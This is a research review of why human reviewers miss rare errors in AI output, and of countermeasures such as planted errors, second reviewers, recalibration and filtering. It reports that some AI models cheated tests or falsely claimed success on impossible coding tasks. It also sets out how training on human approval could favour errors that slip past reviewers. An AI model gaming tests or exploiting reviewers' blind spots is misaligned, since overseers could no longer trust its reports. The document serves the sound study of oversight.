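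When its instructions gave the true error rate, the AI reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of reviews it looked up either all nine figures or none. It checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews at an error rate of 2%, and checked everything in every review at 10% and above. When the instructions gave the error rate as 3% and it was really 30%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. None got through when the instructions gave the true rate of 30%. Adding a warning to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

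Lijo says that the experiment provides no direct evidence about people, and that a model following the costs in its instructions doesn't represent a tired programmer well. The experiment also can't measure misses at low error rates, because none of the briefs in the 2% condition contained an error. But it does illustrate how an average miss rate can mislead. If a reviewer checks either everything or nothing, an average of 22.5% describes neither kind of review, and the overall rate depends mostly on what the reviewer believes about the AI.

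People would have to check many drafts to show that an AI system is accurate enough for its output to go unchecked. Lijo calculates that someone would have to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors to establish with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.85%.

### Programmers and silent defects

After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment to measure which defects people catch. Thirty-six people who could program in Python used an AI coding agent to complete six short tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first solution was correct in one task, had a *silent defect* in another, and had an obvious defect in the third. The obvious defects failed an automatic check, and a comment explained the problem, but the silent defects passed the check.

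The instructions said that the check covered only basic functions and that passing it didn't guarantee correct code. Participants could read the code, test it with their own examples, edit it or question the agent, and they worked at their own pace. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge together with an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance should have been zero.

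The programmers fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, a miss rate of 61% if failing to fix a defect counts as a miss. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they failed as when they succeeded, so asking them how sure they were would have been a poor way to find the missed defects.

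Rarity can't explain these misses, because four of each person's six tasks contained a defect, and half of the solutions that passed the check were wrong. Participants may have expected fewer errors because of their everyday experience with AI, at least at first. After the first round, the researchers showed them how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. That could reflect suspicion, practice or both. Even knowing that silent defects occurred, participants still failed to fix about half of them.

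Most of the failures didn't come from approving code without checking it at all. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what each person did:

| Where the review failed | Tasks |
|---|---|
| No check beyond the required automatic one | 6 |
| Only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Checks for a specific problem, but not the one present | 5 |
| A test exposed the defect, but the person misread the result | 5 |
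| The person recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Total | 43 |

In the first three rows, which make up about four-fifths of the failures, people never produced evidence that could expose the defect. In Drury's terms, these were mostly failures of search rather than decision. However, some people may have read the faulty line and judged it correct, which wouldn't appear in the record of their tests. People also failed to fix the defect in 4 of the 30 tasks where they recognised it by testing for it.

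People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into making the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that slower checking finds more errors. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only seven people were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

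The miss rate also depended heavily on the defect. People fixed 75% of the silent defects in the easiest task but only 8% in the hardest. The overall figure of 61% is an average over the six defects the researchers chose, and a different six could have given a very different number.

A visible failure seemed to make people check more carefully, but only briefly. Programmers fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task with an obvious defect, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If the effect fades that fast, it would do little to help someone who sees hundreds of correct outputs between errors.

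Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive, because only six people had a correct task in between. The size of the drop is another reason for doubt. Programmers fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the obvious one in a round, so if the failure had made people alert and the alertness had then worn off, detection should have returned to about 39%, not fallen to 9%. The correct task may have made people unusually trusting. With only 11 tasks, chance and differences in difficulty are also plausible, though adjusting for each task's difficulty didn't remove the difference.

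### An answer already on the screen

When an AI system proposes an answer, people may accept it or shift their own judgment towards it. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested whether experts notice when an AI judge gives a teaching video the wrong score. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos without help on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons and rated how far they agreed with each one. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had planted errors.

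The experts disagreed with the AI on 44% of the planted errors and missed the other 56%. They also disagreed with 10% of the scores that were about right. Detection rose from 29% for two-point errors to 55% for four-point errors.

Dong and colleagues report false alarms as well as hits, so we can estimate why the experts missed so many errors. The two rates imply a d′ of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 0.7. With the same d′ and a criterion of zero, the experts would have missed about 29% of the errors and had a false alarm rate of about 29%. Some of the misses came from reluctance to disagree with the AI, but the larger problem was that the experts couldn't easily tell wrong scores from right ones. Judging a video's teaching quality is partly subjective, and the experts often disagreed with one another before they saw the AI's scores.

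Reviewers can also miss errors because they don't know enough about the subject. One biology video placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation on their first viewing, though one said they didn't know enough to judge it. The AI judge flagged the mistake. Reviewers can therefore miss errors that the AI system under review would catch if it checked its own kind of work.

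Dong and colleagues also found that experts, who had scored each video before seeing the AI's answer, seldom changed their scores after disagreeing with it. The researchers treat this as a gap between detecting a problem and acting on it, but an expert who thinks the AI is wrong has good reason to keep their original score. Low revision rates would be more worrying if the AI's score took effect unless the expert changed it, as an agent's action takes effect when a user approves it.

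Experiments on breast screening support the idea that people should look for themselves before they see the machine's answer. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, had people search mammograms, few of which showed cancer. A computer aid marked suspicious areas, sometimes wrongly. Earlier research had found that correct marks improved people's performance and incorrect ones worsened it. Kunar found that people missed fewer cancers overall if they searched each image before seeing the marks, and that their false alarms didn't increase. Letting people decide whether to see the marks helped less, because few chose to see them.

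Accurate marks are one of the few things that reduce the low-prevalence effect, according to *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*. A reviewer who gives up the benefit of accurate marks to avoid the harm of inaccurate ones may end up no better off. The marks may be part of the problem, since they draw the eye to one place and cover some of the tissue. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) therefore tested a written message beside the image instead of marks, and varied how certain the message sounded.

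The Greek teachers in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) had an easier task than the video experts. Each of the 1,339 teachers saw a student's exercise with a score of 5 out of 10 and a list that marked each of its five answers as correct or incorrect. To check the score, they only had to add up the marks. The score was always wrong, too low for some teachers and too high for others, and the researchers randomly attributed it to a human colleague or an AI grader.

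*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* measures how far a teacher's revised score lies from the fair one. This design removes the two main difficulties in reviewing code, knowing where to look and recognising what is wrong. A teacher who leaves the score alone has either not done the sum or decided not to overrule the grader. Each teacher saw only one score, so neither fatigue nor a learned expectation that errors are rare could explain an unchanged score. In Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), one of the researchers says that people tend to assume human oversight works instead of testing it.

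DHInsights describes a set of experiments in which doctors were no better at spotting an AI system's mistakes than members of the public had been in an earlier study. The system classified patients by how sensitive they were to a treatment. In one experiment, patients recovered just as often without the treatment, but doctors still judged it moderately effective for patients in the low-sensitivity group.

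People can also trust AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent evidence, although both may rest on the same features of an image. A radiologist who underweights a good AI system will overrule it too often when it is right, which adds false alarms, but is less likely to accept its errors. The risk of complacency therefore depends on the task and the people, so a safety argument can't assume a fixed level of it.

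### From common errors to rare ones

AI errors were much more common in each of these experiments than in the output of a reliable system. The table compares Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, which had only one error per session, with the two experiments that yield a miss rate.

| Reviewers | Share of outputs with a planted error | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers checking code | 4 of 6 tasks, 2 of them silent | 61% of silent defects | Not reported |
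| Experts checking video scores | 34 of 120 scores | 56% | 10% |
| Paid testers checking an agent's commands | 1 command per session | 86% | Not reported |

The test with the rarest errors had the highest miss rate, as the low-prevalence effect predicts. But the tests also differed in their tasks, people and types of error, so the comparison is not evidence that rarity caused the difference. For example, a dangerous command may have been harder to recognise than a wrong score.

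A direct test would give reviewers the same errors at several error rates, from one in two outputs to one in several hundred, and count misses and false alarms at each rate. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) varied how often an AI system was wrong, but they measured people's willingness to use it, not how many of its errors people missed.

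The 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five of them wrong. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. Under the bidding rules, people did best by bidding what they thought the chance was worth. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

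If participants had expected the tool to succeed as often for them as it had in the demonstration, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. These values fall by 20 cents, but the bids fell by 6. Doubts about their own ability to write good prompts may have made people bid less and respond less to the tool's record, but the result still suggests that ten examples change people's expectations only modestly. Reviewers may be similarly slow to notice that an AI system has gone from 1 error in 100 to 1 in 1,000, because they would have to check hundreds of outputs to see the difference. If so, they may not reduce their checking as sharply as Lijo's model implies, or they may have stopped checking long before it was justified to do so.

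The 97% approval rate among Claude Code users is also inconclusive because it doesn't show how many approved actions were dangerous.

### Errors that survive human approval

Reviewers' judgments can also change the errors they face later. Developers train many AI systems on human feedback, which makes outputs that people approve of more likely and outputs that they reject less likely. This training can discourage errors that reviewers spot and may reinforce errors that they approve. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that the remaining errors will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

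An example shows how this could raise the miss rate without any change in the reviewers. Suppose an AI system makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones in 10,000 outputs, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Suppose also that each round of training removes errors in proportion to how often reviewers catch them.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Total errors | Errors missed | Miss rate |
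|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| After one round | 5 | 45 | 50 | 41 | 82% |
| After two rounds | 0.5 | 40.5 | 41 | 36.5 | 89% |

In this example, each round of training reduces the number of errors that get past the reviewer, but by much less than the drop in the AI's error rate suggests. After two rounds, the AI makes 59% fewer errors, while the number the reviewer misses has fallen by only 27%. Someone who assumed the reviewer still missed 50% of errors, as at the start, would expect about 20 missed errors instead of 36.5.

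The example assumes that training only removes errors. Bowkis and colleagues think it could also make the remaining errors harder to spot, because a system can earn approval for work that only looks right. They cite tests in which developers gave their models impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These results show that AI systems sometimes present failure as success, but they don't show that the systems learned to do this from human approval.

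Mitchell and colleagues describe how complacency could contribute to this process. Tired or inattentive reviewers approve outputs that are confident and easy to skim. If developers treat those approvals as evidence of good work, training will favour such outputs, and reviewers will have less reason to look closely. This can happen without developers intending it, whenever they reward approval that no longer depends on careful review.

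Both papers make arguments but don't measure how far the process has gone. Its strength in practice depends on what else developers train on. Where they can test outputs automatically, as they often can with code, training can also remove errors that human reviewers would miss. But the defects that survive are then the ones that pass the tests, as did the silent defects that Dissanayake and colleagues gave their programmers. Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about work such as judging whether a body of safety research supports its conclusion, where no automatic test exists and experts disagree about the right answer. For that work, human approval may be the only training signal, and nobody has an independent count of the errors it lets through.

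## Planted errors, second reviewers and other countermeasures

If reviewers miss errors because errors are rare, an organisation can make errors more common by planting known ones among the outputs that people check. It can also add a second reviewer, change how reviewers give their answers, or send them only the outputs most likely to be wrong. Researchers have tested most of these measures on people who search for letters, weapons or tumours, but hardly any of them on people who check AI output.

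### Planted errors

Wolfe and colleagues got one of the first good results in 2007, in an experiment that Chen and Howe (2016) describe in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. People searched 1,000 simulated baggage X-rays without feedback, and 2% of the bags contained a weapon. Among these, the researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 bags in which half the bags contained a weapon and people got feedback on every bag. The miss rate was then no higher in the ordinary bags than in the bursts. The bursts seem to have kept searchers' criterion as lenient as it would be for common targets. False alarms also rose, and sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same.

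The bursts added 400 bags to the original 1,000, and each one's effect wears off within a few dozen searches. Bursts also made the criterion more lenient among the cytologists and newly trained airport screeners described earlier. d′ rose in both studies too, though the screeners may have improved partly through practice.

Airports plant targets continuously. In *threat image projection*, software inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports it, the software immediately shows that the threat was fake. Many countries require this, mainly to train and monitor screeners, according to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In the United States, a screener whose monthly score falls below a set standard has to retrain. Muhl-Richardson, Parker and colleagues (2021), in *Improved X-ray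 baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training*, point out that a screener might never see a real threat in a whole career, so the projected ones would then be the only threats to learn from on the job.

Airports that adopted the system detected more threats than airports that hadn't, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. But the performance data are classified, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from screeners expecting more threats. Real threats are so rare that it is hard to measure detection without using projected images. If researchers did use them, the improvement might also be limited to threats like those in the image library.

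Becker and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether planting targets helps people find the other targets. In one, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays with feedback raised the share of ordinary Ts the students found. Spreading planted Ts through the session worked about as well as presenting the extra displays in a single burst.

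The students in that experiment knew exactly what they were looking for, and the planted targets matched it. A second group of 160 students therefore looked for either a T or an O, each present in 10% of the ordinary displays. The larger the share of Ts among the planted targets, the more the students improved at finding ordinary Ts, and the same was true of Os. When every planted target was the same letter, the students improved most at finding that letter and didn't improve at all at finding the other.

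An eye-tracking experiment with 32 students helped to explain why. One letter accounted for 80% of the planted targets. Planting raised overall detection from 68% to 76%, mainly because students were more likely to look at the target. They didn't search for longer. Before correctly deciding that a display contained no target, they looked at about 16.8 of its 24 items with planting and 16.5 without it. But planting changed the order of their search, so that they looked first at items resembling the letter they had seen most often. In the other three experiments, which had no eye tracking, planted targets made people slightly slower to say "no", so longer searches may sometimes contribute.

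Becker and colleagues also tested whether the feedback was necessary, with 81 students and the same 80:20 split. Detection of the frequently planted letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, and the benefit was similar with and without feedback. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from the higher frequency of targets. Feedback may have helped people find the less frequently planted letter, but the effect is significant only on a one-sided test.

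The researchers chose T and O because the two letters share almost no visual features. Planted errors might help more widely when the targets belong to a familiar category. In the 2007 experiments, people looking for any kind of tool found a rare tool more often if another tool appeared frequently. But including a water bottle in 44% of bags did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. Becker and colleagues suggest that planting a mixture of guns, knives and bombs might prepare people for weapons in general, though they say this needs testing.

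A company could similarly plant many kinds of AI error and hope that its reviewers become more suspicious of everything. Raising prevalence from 0.1% to 10% in a stream of 10,000 outputs would take about 1,100 planted errors. The easiest errors to plant are ones that somebody has already caught. If Bowkis and colleagues are right that training leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch, planting old errors would direct reviewers' attention to the kinds that are disappearing. Planted errors are still useful against known, persistent kinds of error, and a company can use them to measure how many of those a reviewer misses.

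### The price in false alarms

Reviewers could spend the time they give to planted targets on a second reading instead, and Chen and Howe compared the two uses. In breast screening in the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles any disagreement. In Chen and Howe's alternative, only one person reads each image. The time saved goes to extra images that always contain a target, which raised prevalence from 4% to 44% in their experiments. One or two other people then check whatever the reader flags. Chen and Howe told participants about the planted targets because a clinic couldn't deceive its radiologists.

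When the target was a faint letter T, people probably found more targets with planting than with double reading, and their d′ may have risen slightly. When the target was a fuzzy disc that looked more like a tumour, they probably also found more targets with planting, but false alarms nearly tripled to about 20% and d′ showed no improvement. Chen and Howe concluded that they couldn't recommend a clinical trial.

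Only seven pairs of students did the initial double reading in each experiment, so the estimates are imprecise. The two procedures also combined people's answers differently, but this can't explain the extra false alarms. With planting, an image counted as flagged only if the reader and at least one checker flagged it, which is stricter than requiring a majority of any three people.

By contrast, planted targets in Becker and colleagues' experiments raised detection without raising false alarms. Their students almost never mistook an L for a T, so they could say "yes" more readily with few extra false alarms. A fuzzy disc on a noisy background is easier to confuse with harmless patches, and many AI errors are probably more like the disc. For example, the experts who checked an AI judge's video scores had a d′ of only about 1.1. At a false alarm rate of 20%, a reviewer of 10,000 outputs would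 flag about 2,000 correct ones to catch at most ten errors.

### Second reviewers and majority votes

Researchers disagree about whether a second searcher helps when targets are rare, and about what one experiment found. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues had two people search the same bags. Chen and Howe describe the result as a failure, because when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, cite the same paper as evidence that double reading reduces the low-prevalence effect. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that pairs missed significantly fewer cancers than single readers in a later laboratory experiment with mammograms.

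The disagreement may be partly about what counts as success. If two people search and either can flag a target, they will usually miss fewer targets than one person would, whether targets are rare or common. The low-prevalence effect shrinks only if the second person helps more when targets are rare than when they are common. An organisation that wants fewer misses can benefit from a second reviewer even if the effect does not shrink.

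The benefit of adding a second reviewer depends on whether the two reviewers miss the same errors. If each misses 30% of errors, the pair will miss 9% if their misses are unrelated and 30% if they miss exactly the same ones. Reviewers who have learned from the same stream of output that errors are rare, and who find the same errors difficult, are likely to fall between these extremes.

The result also depends on how the organisation combines the reviewers' answers. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* shows that a majority vote can make misses more frequent. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which students judged whether white blood cells were blasts, which the experiment treated as cancerous. The students knew what share of the cells were blasts but got no feedback during the main task. When blasts made up 10% of the cells, individual students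 missed 51.1% of them. The miss rate rose when Epping and colleagues took the majority of seven randomly chosen students' answers to each image.

A vote among three people shows why. Suppose each has the same probability p of recognising an error, and their answers are independent. The majority catches the error if all three recognise it, or if any two do and the third doesn't:

$$P(\text{majority catches it}) = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

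If three people review independently and each has a 0.489 chance of catching an error, all three catch it about 11.7% of the time and exactly two catch it about 36.7% of the time. The majority therefore catches 48.4% of errors and misses 51.6%. With seven people, the miss rate rises to about 52.4%. Voting strengthens whichever answer is more common, so it reduces misses only when each person catches more than half the errors.

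The organisation could instead act whenever any one of the three reviewers objects. The error then gets through only if all three miss it, which has probability (1 − p)³. The table compares the two rules, again for independent reviewers. Its last row uses the miss rate of the paid testers in Anthropic's study of dangerous commands.

| Miss rate of one reviewer | Misses, majority of three | Misses, any one of three can object |
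|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21.6% | 2.7% |
| 51.1% | 51.6% | 13.3% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 34.3% |
| 86.4% | 95.0% | 64.5% |

If three people like those testers had decided on each command by majority vote, they would have stopped only 5% of the dangerous ones. Letting any one of them block a command would have stopped about 35%, but this rule also produces more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 3% of correct outputs, a group of three flags 8.7% of them when one objection is enough and only 0.3% when a majority is required. Adding reviewers would also help less than the table suggests if they tend to miss the same errors.

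Several reviewers can also each look for something different. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes an experiment by Menneer and colleagues in which people missed fewer rare targets when each searched for one type than when one person searched for every type. Keeping several targets in mind is harder than keeping one, especially if the targets look different from each other. For AI-written code, one reviewer could look for security holes while another compares the program with its requirements. However, this might leave no one responsible for finding other kinds of errors.

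### Feedback, probabilities and recalibration

Epping and colleagues also tried to correct the low-prevalence effect on DiagnosUs, a commercial online platform where people label medical images in contests for small cash prizes. A third of the images in the contest have known answers. Participants get feedback on these images, and their scores on them determine who wins. They get no feedback on the rest, which are the images the platform's customers need labeled.

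The field experiment had 290 participants, and blasts made up 20% of the images without feedback. Among the images with feedback, blasts made up 20% for some participants and 50% for others. The 50% condition, called *balanced feedback*, reduced misses on the images without feedback but increased false alarms, making the two kinds of error more evenly matched. Like bursts and planted targets, balanced feedback seems to work by making people expect more targets, but it doesn't require extra images because it uses the checks that the platform already makes on its workers.

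Some participants answered yes or no, while others gave the probability that the cell was a blast. Individuals in both groups missed 35–40% of the blasts when blasts made up 20% of the feedback images, as they did of the other images. The researchers also combined nine people's answers to each image. The combined yes-or-no answers were wrong on 28% of the blasts, and the averaged probabilities were wrong on far fewer. A person who answers "40%" and one who answers "2%" would both have said "no", so a yes-or-no vote doesn't record the first person's suspicion.

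People still gave probabilities that were too low, so the researchers recalibrated them using the images with known answers. The formula converts a probability p into an adjusted probability f(p):

$$\ln\frac{f(p)}{1-f(p)} = \alpha \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta.$$

The logarithms are of the odds, and α and β are the values that best fit the known answers. A positive β raises every probability, while an α above 1 makes answers more extreme. In one set of group answers, about three-quarters of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 1.7, an average of 35% becomes 75%, which changes the group's answer from "no" to "yes". An average of 5% becomes only 22%, so the group still says "no". Recalibration can therefore remove many misses while adding few false alarms.

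Recalibrating each person separately raised individual misses to about 58% and group misses to about 55%. Someone who completed the minimum 200 images would have seen only about 13 blasts with known answers, too few for a reliable correction. When the researchers also recalibrated the group averages, group misses fell to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. Image classifiers trained on these labels also missed fewer blasts than classifiers trained on the other labels from the 20% condition.

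Recalibration is one of the most promising measures for AI review because it can reduce misses without asking reviewers to pay more attention. But a prevalence of 20% is far higher than a reliable AI system's error rate, and nine reviewers per output would be expensive. Recalibration also requires a set of errors that resemble the ones reviewers will face. In the experiment, the images with known answers were a random sample from the same collection as the others. A company that recalibrated its reviewers on simple coding bugs would learn how much they underestimate the chance of such bugs, but the correction could be wrong for other errors. If every reviewer put the chance of an error at 1%, the error would probably get through even after recalibration.

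Another change to the question almost removed the low-prevalence effect in the laboratory. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, participants had to pick the item most similar to the target in every display, even those without a target, so they could not give up early and answer "no". But this also means that an item is flagged in every harmless display, and Becker and colleagues note that the effect returned when other researchers then asked people whether the item they had picked was a target.

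An organisation could ask reviewers of AI output, "Which part is most likely to be wrong?" Reviewers wouldn't need to know what kind of error to expect, but they would still have to search and couldn't just click "approve". If they then decide whether that part is wrong, they may dismiss it as readily as before. The organisation could instead test the part or ask someone else to examine it, but each output would take more work.

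### Motivation, pressure and delay

People also miss fewer rare targets if they believe they are doing badly. Kunar and colleagues had 60 people without medical training look for cancers in mammograms at a prevalence of 4%. After each block of trials, one group read that most people missed 20% of cancers but that they were missing about 40%, whatever their real score. This group missed fewer cancers than a group with no feedback but had more false alarms, and d′ didn't change. When another group read that their false alarm rate was also too high, false alarms still rose and misses didn't reliably fall. False feedback like this seems hard to sustain with professionals, who would eventually find out.

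Asking people to do their best or reminding them of the stakes had mixed results in experiments with only 20 people per group. People who signed a pledge to do their best missed fewer Ts in a letter search, but the pledge made no difference to people who searched mammograms. Reading an emotive passage about why detecting breast cancer matters reduced missed cancers, with no detectable change in false alarms. Kunar and colleagues suggest that the pledge worked only on letters because people already care about finding cancer. A reminder of the stakes might therefore help people who approve an AI agent's actions out of habit more than specialists who already know the consequences of a miss.

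Paying people more for finding rare targets reduced the low-prevalence effect in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, but earlier experiments with rewards had conflicting results. Muhl-Richardson and colleagues offered half of 50 novice baggage searchers up to £4 extra for accuracy and found no difference in d′ or criterion. Half the bags contained a threat, so that experiment doesn't show whether pay can offset the effect of rarity. Another limit in AI review is that an employer can reward only the catches it can verify. Paying for every flag would encourage false alarms, and bonuses for planted errors would reward reviewers for finding kinds of error the employer already knows about.

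Forced delays have similar limits to the correction key in Fleck and Mitroff's experiments. They have reduced misses in easy searches, where people answer too hastily, but not in difficult ones such as baggage search. A pause before the "approve" button becomes active might therefore prevent some reflexive approvals of an agent's commands.

Other attempts to make people search more thoroughly have also disappointed. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, divided each display into two parts and found little benefit. Becker and colleagues describe experiments that used an eye tracker to show people which parts of a display they hadn't looked at yet, but this didn't make their searches more complete. Video recording the searchers improved detection overall, though the gap between rare and common targets remained.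 Recording might still be worthwhile in practice, since an organisation benefits from fewer misses even if the gap remains.

Breaks didn't improve detection among the professional airport screeners described earlier, but rotating reviewers between tasks could help. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of decisions about skin lesions, found that prevalence and feedback in one set of images affect people's decisions about the next set. Reviewers who have just worked on a stream with many errors may therefore still be somewhat suspicious when they move to a stream with few. If this effect fades as fast as the effect of the bursts did, they would have to switch every few dozen outputs.

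### Choosing and training reviewers

Some people are much better than others at finding rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an experiment in which 3 of 40 people found none of the rare targets and 8 found all of them. For the same paper, Peltier and Becker then tested 141 students on a search for Ts among Ls and several short tasks. Five measures together explained more than half of the variation in how well people found rare Ts: visual memory, sustained attention, control of attention, introversion, and performance on the same search with common targets.

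Performance on common targets was by far the best predictor of performance on rare ones, with a correlation of 0.67, which alone accounts for about 45% of the variation. An employer could therefore learn a lot about a candidate from a short test in which half the items contain errors. But candidates who find the errors in the test may not be the ones who would find an unfamiliar kind. People who found more rare targets also took longer to decide that no target was present (correlation 0.79), so employers who select them would have to accept slower reviews.

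Training usually teaches people what targets look like, which is of limited use when new targets may look unfamiliar. Muhl-Richardson and colleagues tried teaching people what harmless items look like instead. Sixty novices learned to name X-ray images of threats, safe items or both. They then judged whether each of 168 bags was dangerous, with no threats repeated from training.

| Training | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Criterion c |
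|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats only | 74% | 38% | 1.00 | −0.18 |
| Safe items only | 62% | 15% | 1.46 | 0.42 |
| Both | 70% | 19% | 1.45 | 0.19 |

People who had studied only safe items were better at telling dangerous bags from safe ones (they had a higher d′). But they also called more bags safe, so they missed more threats, 38% compared with 26%. With the same d′ and the threat-trained group's criterion, they would have missed only about 18%. Training on both kinds of item kept nearly all of the improvement in d′ and made people less reluctant to call a bag dangerous.

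This approach suits errors of unknown form better than most, since nobody has to predict them. But half the bags in the experiment contained a threat, so the results don't show how training on safe items would work at low prevalence, where people are already too ready to say "safe". Knowing what normal output looks like also won't help reviewers catch AI errors that look normal.

### Filtering the stream

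Prevalence also rises if someone removes the outputs that are probably fine before the reviewer sees them. *How one block of trials influences the next* notes that disease is much more common in images sent to radiologists after an earlier check found something suspicious than in routine screening images. For AI output, the earlier check could be a set of automatic tests or another AI system.

Suppose a filter flags 80% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones, and a person reviews only what it flags. The table applies this filter to 10,000 outputs, ten of which are wrong. The reviewer is the ideal observer described earlier, who has a d′ of 2.5, treats a miss as 99 times worse than a false alarm, and adjusts fully to the prevalence.

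| | No filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs the reviewer sees | 10,000 | about 508 |
| Wrong outputs among them | 10 | 8 |
| Prevalence | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Reviewer's miss rate | 37% | 8% |
| Errors the filter discards | 0 | 2 |
| Errors released in total | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| Reviewer's false alarms | about 150 | about 70 |

The reviewer's own miss rate falls by almost four-fifths, but the number of released errors falls by only about 30%, because most of the errors that still get through never reach the reviewer. The reviewer also has about 20 times as long for each output, which could reduce misses further. But the correct outputs that a filter flags are likely to look odd and so be harder to tell from errors than ordinary outputs are, which could lower the reviewer's d′.

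The filter in this example helps only if the reviewer's miss rate falls enough to make up for the 20% of errors the filter discards. A reviewer who catches 63% of errors without the filter has to catch at least 79% of the errors it flags, or the organisation will release more errors than before. Real reviewers may not adjust as fully as the ideal observer does, especially if they don't know how much more common errors have become.

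Errors of a kind that the filter can't recognise are the greatest danger. If it flags them no more often than correct outputs, 95% of them never reach the reviewer. Without the filter, the same reviewer would have caught 63% of them, provided they were no harder for a person to spot than other errors. An organisation can reduce this risk by also giving reviewers a random sample of the unflagged outputs. But a sample of 500 from the roughly 9,500 would have only about a 5% chance of including any particular error that the filter missed, and errors in the sample would be as rare as they were before filtering.

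## What human reliability methods assume about checkers

Some errors will get past any system of review, and a risk calculation needs an estimate of how many. Engineers in nuclear power, rail and the chemical industry have made such estimates for decades, mostly in four steps. The analyst defines the task and what counts as failing at it, looks up a base probability of failure for tasks of that kind, and multiplies it by factors for conditions such as time pressure or a confusing display. If the calculation relies on several people, the analyst then adjusts for dependence, because one person's failure can make another's more likely.

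### Checkers in the nuclear handbook

The best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann set out in the final version of their handbook in 1983. One of its tables estimates how often a checker in a nuclear plant fails to notice somebody else's error in normal operation. These are its main entries:

| Kind of check | Probability of missing the error |
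|---|---|
| Routine check with written materials, such as a list of valve positions | 0.1 |
| Routine check without written materials | 0.2 |
| Special one-off check, with something to alert the checker | 0.05 |
| Check that involves active work, such as taking a measurement | 0.01 |
| Routine check by a second checker, or by the person who reads out the procedure in a two-person team | 0.5 |
| Check of equipment that affects the checker's own safety | 0.001 |

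Each value has an error factor of 5, so the true probability could plausibly be five times higher or lower. For a routine check with a written list, the range is 0.02 to 0.5.

The assumed probability that a checker misses an error depends on how active the check is and how much the checker has at stake, but not on how often errors occur. A technician's assumed chance of missing a closed valve is 0.1 whether colleagues leave 1 valve in 10 closed or 1 in 10,000.

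The handbook's 0.1 may already reflect how rare errors are. Its estimate for skipping an item on a long checklist is 0.003, so a checker of that work would encounter about 3 errors in 1,000 items. If the 0.1 describes checking under those conditions, an analyst who raised it to allow for the low-prevalence effect would count the effect twice. But the values rest heavily on expert judgement, and it isn't clear what prevalence the experts had in mind.

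### When one failure makes another likelier

Let N be the probability that a person fails at a task when nothing else has gone wrong. THERP has five formulas for the probability that this person fails after someone else has failed. The formulas also appear in a 2009 training course from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator.

| Dependence | Probability of failure after an earlier failure | If N = 0.1 | If N = 0.001 |
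|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.145 | 0.051 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
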